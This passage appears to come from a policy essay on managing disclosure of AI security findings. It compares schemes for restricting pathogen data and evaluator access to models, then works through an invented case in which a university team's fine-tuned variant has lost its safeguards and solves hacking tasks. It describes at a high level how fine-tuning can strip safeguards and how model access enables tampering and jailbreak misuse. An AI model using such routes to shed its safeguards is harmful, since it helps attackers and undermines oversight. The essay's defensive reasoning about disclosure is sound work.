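In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that could train biological AI models. Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would require managed and logged access, and level 2 would require users to have accredited identities. Level 3 would add approval of each use, and level 4 would add screening in advance.

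At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they would bring their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. A team with a sensitive training file could set up a smaller version, so that other researchers could study the file without receiving a copy. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such environments are expensive and want public funding for them.

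Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate how much seven types of outside evaluator access to a closed model contribute to different security risks. The types range from asking the model questions to changing its weights. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes little.

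Permission to change a model, including by fine-tuning it, is the riskiest type of access overall. It is rated high-risk for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it to cause harm, and keeping access after the agreed period. Access to training data is rated high-risk for reconstructing a model's abilities, which is a reason to treat a team's data as more than supporting material for a paper.

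Asking questions is among the least risky types, with a medium rating for causing harm. That rating seems too low for a variant without safeguards, which would answer a harmful request without a jailbreak. The ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative.

### Whether the schemes consider what outsiders could get anyway

| Scheme | Material | Does existing availability count? | When to review |
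|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Jailbreak results and attack materials | In part | At version 1.1 of the benchmark |
| Frontier Model Forum | Results and methods of biology tests | For naming models and for public benchmarks | For vulnerabilities, after a fix or a set period |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | New pathogen data | Yes, by leaving out existing data | Regularly, by an independent board |
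| Hurel and colleagues | Evaluators' access to closed models | No | Periodically |

MLCommons comes closest to addressing re-derivability. Maple and colleagues recommend considering whether a disclosure only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. Yet MLCommons withholds its attack set, even though all the techniques came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. It does so partly because developers could train their models to pass a public test without making them safer in general, and partly because exact prompts and code would make misuse easier. An outsider could probably find many of the same techniques, but would have to work out which ones were effective and how to use them.

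The Frontier Model Forum defaults to caution and widens access only when it is highly confident that this won't create new dangers. A team using its tiers would keep a specific vulnerability private without first estimating how many people could discover it. This avoids overconfident estimates but may keep harmless material from researchers who need it.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a rule that is easier to apply. It covers only newly created data, so nobody has to guess what attackers could find. The rule is crude, because it could restrict new data that adds little to what is already public. It makes one exception for serious outbreaks, when policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible because rapid sharing could save lives.

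Hurel and colleagues ask only how much harder an attack on a closed model would be without a given type of access. They exclude open-weight models, so a variant could get a high rating even if a model that anyone can download were just as useful to an attacker. A team would have to compare the variant with open-weight models itself.

### An illustration: one team's decision

This case is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A university team has fine-tuned a closed model that ordinary customers can still train. The variant has lost its safeguards and solves 70 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The best downloadable model solves 50 per cent of them after the team removes its safeguards. The team has the hosted variant, the training data and a written recipe.

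The team estimates that 100 people would misuse the variant if they could, and that at least 20 of them would get an equivalent within a year without the team's help. It would accept at most five more misusers for the sake of research. It then estimates how many of the 100 would have the variant or an equivalent after each possible public release.

| What the team makes public | Misusers with the variant or an equivalent | Added by the release |
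|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 |
| The finding | 22 | 2 |
| The finding and the data | 35 | 15 |
| The finding and the full recipe | 50 | 30 |
| Use of the variant | 100 | 80 |

Only the finding stays within the limit. The table adds each item to what the team has already published.

The team chooses ten vetted researchers and doesn't expect any of them to misuse the variant, so the main danger is a leak. The team can disable a stolen login, but it can do nothing once someone copies the data, and as many as 15 more people may then end up with an equivalent variant.

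| Audience | What it gets | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The finding, with test scores, the number of attempts and the study's limitations | After the provider has had time to fix the flaw |
| Vetted researchers | Use of the hosted variant, and analysis of the data on the team's own server | Logged sessions, a cap on questions, logins that expire after a month, and no copies of the data |
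| Provider only | The full recipe, including which checks the job passed | Immediately |

The provider already has the training file because the team uploaded it, but it needs the recipe to find out why its checks failed. The vetted researchers can test most of the team's claims by prompting the variant and examining the data. They can't independently repeat the training, which is a real loss to science, but they could ask the provider to rerun the job and let them test the result.

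The team plans to review the decision every three months, and also whenever the provider fixes the flaw, the provider announces the base model's retirement, a stronger open-weight model appears, or something leaks. A retirement notice sets a deadline for the researchers' tests. The team can later relax any restriction, but it can tighten only those on the hosted variant and on access to its server, so it starts with tight restrictions.

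Suppose that six months later, people are circulating versions of a new open-weight model that solves 70 per cent of the hacking tasks without its safeguards. The team now estimates that 60 of the 100 misusers have an equivalent to the hosted variant. Opening the hosted variant to the public would still give the other 40 access to this capability, mostly people who can't run or modify such a large model themselves.

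The team tests the data separately, because training on it might improve the new model even though that model already matches the variant. The team trains a private copy of the new model on the data. If the score rises from 70 to 85 per cent, attackers could still get something from the data that they can't get otherwise, so the team keeps it on its server. If the score stays at 70 per cent and the provider has fixed its service, publishing the data would probably add very few misusers, and the team could release it.

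The result would be different for a variant of an old model that had lost its safeguards but learned no new skill. If equally useful open-weight models were already widely available, perhaps 95 of the 100 misusers would have an equivalent. The team could then publish the data without exceeding its limit, as long as it had first told the provider about the flaw and checked that the data didn't make newer models more dangerous.
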